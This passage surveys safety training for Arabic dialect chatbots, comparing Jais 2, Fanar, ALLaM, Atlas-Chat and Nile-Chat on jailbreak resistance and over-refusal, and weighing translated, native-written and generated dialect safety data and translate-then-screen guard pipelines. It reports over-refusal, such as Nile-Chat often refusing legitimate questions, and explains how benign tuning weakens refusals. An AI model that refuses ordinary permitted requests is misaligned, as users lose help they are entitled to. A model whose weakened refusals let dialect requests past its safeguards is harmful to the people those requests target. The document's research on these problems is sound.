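*Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports that developers fine-tuned the first Jais on safety instructions and added safety prompts, keyword filters and external classifiers to its public chat service. Keyword filters are a weak defense in dialect because one word can have many spellings.

Jais 2 has two main kinds of safety data. The first is 116,000 generated questions with safe answers. The developers took the risk types from the test by Ashraf and colleagues, divided them into 30 narrower ones, and wrote instructions for each. About 66,000 of the pairs concern regional subjects such as elections, wars and megaprojects, so more than half of this data mainly teaches the model how to discuss politics rather than how to refuse to help with fraud or violence.

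The second kind comes from 30 public datasets of offensive language in several dialects. A language model explained in MSA why each post was or wasn't offensive, and the developers dropped posts where its analysis disagreed with the human label. This check and the removal of duplicates and very short posts reduced the set from 205,125 posts to 136,393. The check probably caught many labeling errors, but it may also have removed posts whose dialect the model misread, and those are among the most useful for training. Training on these posts teaches a model to recognize abuse, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

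Jais 2 was probably also trained on some safety examples in dialect, because its training data included the Moroccan and Egyptian instruction sets built for Atlas-Chat and Nile-Chat, two dialect models described below.

The 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 gave safe answers 81% of the time on Ashraf and colleagues' general questions, as scored by a newer judge. *Jais 2* reports 88% for the first Fanar, 85% for ALLaM and 81% for Falcon-H1, a model from the developers of Falcon-Arabic. Jais 2 did not score higher than these models, even though its developers generated training data from the test's own categories.

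Adding a written safety prompt at the start of each conversation had a clearer effect. With the prompt, the share of unsafe answers from the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 fell from 17% to 12% on general questions, and from 11% to 1% on regional questions graded from a government's viewpoint. However, the prompt instructs the model to be neutral and brief about politics, and the revised grading for regional questions rewards neutral answers and refusals. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that the model became less likely to help with harm.

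The developers of the first Fanar model generated separate training data for Arabic and English, according to *Fanar* (2025). They fine-tuned Fanar 2 in several rounds, then trained it on 280,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Some pairs came from public collections. For others, the developers sorted answers that users had flagged, wrote prompts on the same themes, and generated a good and a bad answer to each. They also paired disliked answers from the logs with improved versions. Users' complaints probably bring in some dialect, but *Fanar 2.0* doesn't report how much.

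It does compare several models on a collection of safety tests. Higher scores are better in every column, including the last.

| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Safety and alignment | Avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2, 7B | 81.6 | 98.1 | 84.1 |
| Fanar 2, 27B | 59.7 | 86.5 | 94.7 |
| Jais 2, 70B | 58.9 | 93.6 | 87.6 |
| Karnak, 40B | 57.5 | 90.5 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 48.0 | 92.8 | 94.6 |

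*Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.*

Fanar's developers describe its 86.5 for safety and alignment as strong, but that was the lowest score among the nine models they compared. Fanar 2 resisted jailbreaks better than Gemma 3 but did worse on the ordinary safety tests. Both started from the same pretrained model, so these differences come from later training. ALLaM was the safest of the five models but refused more harmless requests than the others, much as in the refusal study described earlier.

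*ALLaM* (2024) mentions "comprehensive safety training" during the alignment phase and advises anyone building on the model to run their own safety tests. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) tested a later, larger version through its public chat service and found that it reliably declined harmful instructions.

For leading general models, the best evidence on safety in dialect comes from outside testers. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about as few unsafe answers in dialect as Fanar 2. This suggests a model can refuse well in dialect without being built mainly for Arabic, though its developers may have used some dialect safety data.

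### Models tuned for one dialect

The most direct way to improve a model's command of a dialect is to tune it on thousands of examples in that dialect. Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2024) did this for Moroccan Arabic in *Atlas-Chat*. They tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, which had already been trained to follow instructions, on 458,000 examples. About a third were translations of English instructions, and the rest included translation exercises, stories and questions about Wikipedia pages.

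The tuning improved the model's writing much more than its knowledge. The 9-billion-parameter Atlas-Chat had a BLEU score of 28 on translation, compared with 0.9 for the original Gemma. On Moroccan exam questions, Atlas-Chat's accuracy was 58% and Gemma's was 36%. But when each question included three solved examples, Atlas-Chat scored 59% and Gemma 56%. Gemma's training had evidently already covered most of the answers, and the examples mainly helped with the format.

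*Nile-Chat*, a similar project for Egyptian, shows the same pattern. Its 12-billion-parameter model scored only one point above the corresponding Gemma 3 on exam questions (63% to 62%) but far above it on translating short texts (32 to 5). Later work on Moroccan has also aimed to improve models' ability. *GemMaroc* (2025) describes a small model, Al-Atlas, that beat the smallest Atlas-Chat by nearly 10% in human ratings.

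None of these scores measures safety, and a model that scores higher is not necessarily safer. The next table combines results from *Fanar 2.0* on knowledge questions in Egyptian with the flagged-answer rates from Abdelnasser and colleagues.

| Model | Egyptian knowledge questions answered correctly | Harmful Egyptian requests with flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 64% | 5.8% |
| Fanar 2 | 66% | 12.9% |
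| Karnak | 72% | 24.8% |

The model that did best on the Egyptian questions was the least safe in Egyptian, so a developer can't use a good dialect score as evidence of safety. The table doesn't show that understanding dialect makes a model less safe, because three models are too few to establish a trend and they differ in size and training. Fluency is an even weaker guide than a dialect score, because the evaluation of ALLaM 34B found that its dialect answers stayed fluent even when they were inaccurate.

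### Why harmless tuning can weaken refusals

Tuning changes a model's weights so that answers like those in the new data become more likely. If almost every new example is a helpful answer to a harmless request, training does little to reinforce refusals, and it doesn't penalize changes that also make the model more helpful with harmful requests. Refusals can therefore weaken even if the new data contains nothing harmful. This effect might be worst in the new dialect, where nearly all the recent examples are helpful answers.

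The Arabic projects had similar losses in other skills. Training Fanar on long documents made it worse at the short tasks it had learned before, and its developers had to add another round of training to restore the balance between long and short tasks. Shang and colleagues found that updating all of Gemma's weights made it lose earlier abilities. They used LoRA instead, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA probably protects refusals to some degree too, but the added weights can still change how the model responds to a harmful request.

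Atlas-Chat could clearly have lost the safety behavior Gemma 2 had learned, because the Moroccan training data contained little to reinforce it. The only part made specifically for safety, less than 1% of the data, was 3,219 offensive YouTube comments paired with replies from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was prompted to answer politely each time. This may teach a model to stay civil when insulted, but it prepares the model poorly for calm requests for help with a crime.

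The translated instructions probably didn't make up for this. Their English source was a general collection without a dedicated safety set. The translator was also told to replace anything culturally unacceptable to Moroccans, which could remove the harmful request from an example meant to teach refusal.

*Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, started with base versions of Gemma 3, which had not been trained as chatbots and so had little safety training to lose. The model had to learn refusal mainly from the Egyptian data, which included translations of three English safety sets with about 111,000 examples before filtering. Some of the preference data was also in Arabizi, where Fanar's refusals were much weaker.

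Neither Atlas-Chat nor Nile-Chat was tested for safety in its paper. Atlas-Chat was tuned from Gemma 2, which is available, so a researcher could easily compare the two by giving them the same harmful and harmless prompts in English, MSA and Moroccan. If Atlas-Chat refused fewer harmful requests in all three, the tuning probably weakened refusal in general. If it refused fewer only in Moroccan, the dialect examples would be the likelier cause. That drop could also come from better comprehension, if Gemma 2 had misread some of the Moroccan requests, so the researcher would need to read the answers.

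### Translating safety data into dialect

Translation is the cheapest way to add safety examples in dialect. A developer takes English or MSA requests paired with good answers, has a model translate both, removes failed translations, and adds the rest to the training data. The developer can translate the same source into every dialect, so the examples cover the same subjects in each.

The choice of translator matters more for Moroccan than it would for MSA. When Shang and colleagues compared translators for Atlas-Chat, the freely available models tended to use more MSA, while GPT-4o and Claude wrote text closer to real Moroccan. A developer who picks a free translator to save money could end up with safety data that is labeled Moroccan but contains a lot of MSA.

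Translators also make errors specific to safety data. They may refuse to translate a harmful request, answer it, or soften it. If a softened request is still paired with the original refusal, the model learns to refuse something harmless. The Nile-Chat team told the translator to preserve the severity of harmful text, removed empty results, and checked for cases where the translator had responded to the text or changed its length too much. These checks would catch a missing translation more easily than a softened one.

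People who tried Nile-Chat after this stage found that it often refused legitimate questions. Softened translations could be one cause, but too many safety examples could have had the same effect even if the translations were accurate. Either way, translating a large amount of safety data was not enough to teach the model which requests in Egyptian Arabic to refuse.

### Collecting data from native speakers

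Developers recruit native speakers of each dialect, who can supply wording and slang that a translator would miss. The speakers get a list of harms and write both harmful and harmless requests, and other speakers check that the requests are labeled correctly. Someone must then write a good answer to each request, because a chatbot can't learn what to say from a label such as "unsafe".

Writing examples by hand takes far more labor than translating them. The native-speaker prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety* took six weeks to write and have labels but no ideal answers. The dataset by Abed and colleagues includes ideal answers written by people, but it is small and entirely in MSA.

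Recruiting native speakers doesn't guarantee much text in dialect. Mubarak and colleagues' participants wrote mostly in MSA when they could choose, so a developer who wants Egyptian has to ask for it. Giving every dialect team the same mix of subjects and of safe and unsafe requests also helps, because a model could otherwise learn to judge requests by their subject alone, as it could from the Palestinian prompts in *ArabicDialectSafety*.

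The measured benefit so far is for classifiers. MARBERTv2 did well in most dialects after training on the *ArabicDialectSafety* prompts, but no version was trained without dialect data for comparison, so its scores don't show how much that data helped.

User complaints, such as those in Fanar's logs, are a cheaper source of natural language. But users also complain about correct refusals, such as a refusal to help read someone else's messages. Developers shouldn't train the model to comply with those requests, so people still have to review the complaints.

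### Generating data and having speakers check it

Generation falls between the other two methods in cost. The developer defines each kind of harm, has a model write requests and answers directly in the dialect, and pays native speakers to correct or reject them. The model can cover many subjects quickly and can write harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

Checking the examples takes the most work. At one minute per example, a speaker would need over 1,900 hours to read a set as large as Jais 2's 116,000 pairs, and that covers only one dialect. Checking a random 300 would take five hours. If the speaker found no errors, the developer could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below 1%, though 1% of the full set would still be 1,160 bad examples. It makes sense to check a sample of the whole set and then read the riskiest categories in full.

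Dialect speakers who review generated training data need to check more than its grammar. A generator may write MSA with a few local words added, or repeat a sentence pattern until the model learns to refuse that pattern instead of harmful requests. The generator's instructions also matter. For disputed territory, Jais 2's generator was told to emphasize sovereignty and represent the country's claims fairly. A Moroccan and an Algerian reviewer might disagree about whether the resulting answer is safe, even if both find the language perfect.

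The overall results for Jais 2 cover generated safety data, labeled posts and ordinary instruction data together, and the scores aren't separated by variety of Arabic, so they don't test this method for dialect.

### Converting a request to MSA before screening it

The fourth remedy leaves the chatbot as it is. When a request arrives in dialect, a translation model converts it to MSA, and a guard model screens the MSA version. If that version passes, the chatbot receives the original request. A developer can add this to an existing product without new safety data, but the extra step costs money and slows each answer.

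Converting dialect to MSA before screening works only if the conversion preserves the harmful meaning. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests written in MSA and 75% of those in Moroccan, and translation keeps the harmful meaning 85% of the time. If the guard model misses every request that loses its harmful meaning in translation, screening the translations catches about 77% (0.85 × 0.90), hardly better than screening the Moroccan directly.

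Screening both versions and blocking a request if either is flagged would catch about 94% of harmful requests, provided the two screenings make independent mistakes. But if each wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, together they would flag nearly 10%. In practice, both figures would be lower because the mistakes would overlap. For example, both screenings could miss a request with an obscure slang word.

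Translation from dialect is improving. Jais 2 was trained on about 613,000 translation pairs, many of them in dialect. But the dialect collections are largely travel phrases, everyday conversation, subtitles and social media posts. A translator trained on them may handle "where is the station?" very well but mistranslate a local word for a drug. The guard model could also flag a harmless idiom that has been translated literally, such as an Egyptian's remark that he is "dying of hunger".

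The evidence on Arabic is limited. The winning system in OSACT4 converted dialect words to MSA, but we can't tell from the contest's results whether this helped. Researchers could test it with requests that already exist in both the original dialect and an MSA version checked by people. They could convert the dialect originals to MSA by machine, then compare how often a guard model flags each of the three versions.

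### Checking that dialect data doesn't cause over-refusal

Dialect safety data can teach a model to treat dialect itself as a sign of danger when most of the dialect examples are harmful and most of the harmless examples are in MSA.

The training data of one ArGuard winner had this imbalance. *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that all 7,607 safe prompts the team added were in MSA. Judging from the published shares, these additions raised the proportion of safe prompts in MSA from 16% to 54%, while the proportion in dialect stayed at 24%. A classifier could lower its training error by treating dialect as a sign that a prompt is unsafe. The entry still won, but many of the safe test prompts were in MSA, so the overall score would not reveal much about false alarms in dialect.

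The simplest precaution for a chatbot is to pair each harmful dialect request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, the chatbot should refuse an Egyptian who asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing, but help one who asks how to stop other people reading his own. If both requests are in natural Egyptian, the chatbot can't tell them apart by dialect or subject alone.

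The developer then has to test both kinds of request before and after training. These numbers are invented:

| | Harmful Egyptian requests refused | Harmless Egyptian requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dialect safety training | 74% | 8% | 66 points |
| After, model A | 90% | 24% | 66 points |
| After, model B | 90% | 9% | 81 points |

Models A and B would score the same on a test with only harmful requests, even though model A has become more cautious about everything while model B has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The test should also include MSA, which the model handled well before, in case the new data improves its behavior in Egyptian but worsens it in MSA.

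Nile-Chat's developers tried to correct over-refusal with preference training. They had the model answer half of the safety examples again, then trained it to prefer the original answers to its own. If the model had refused a harmless question, it would learn to prefer the helpful answer. If it had correctly refused a harmful one, both answers would be refusals, and it would mostly learn to prefer one wording over another. Shang and colleagues don't report refusal rates before and after this step, so the size of any improvement is unknown.
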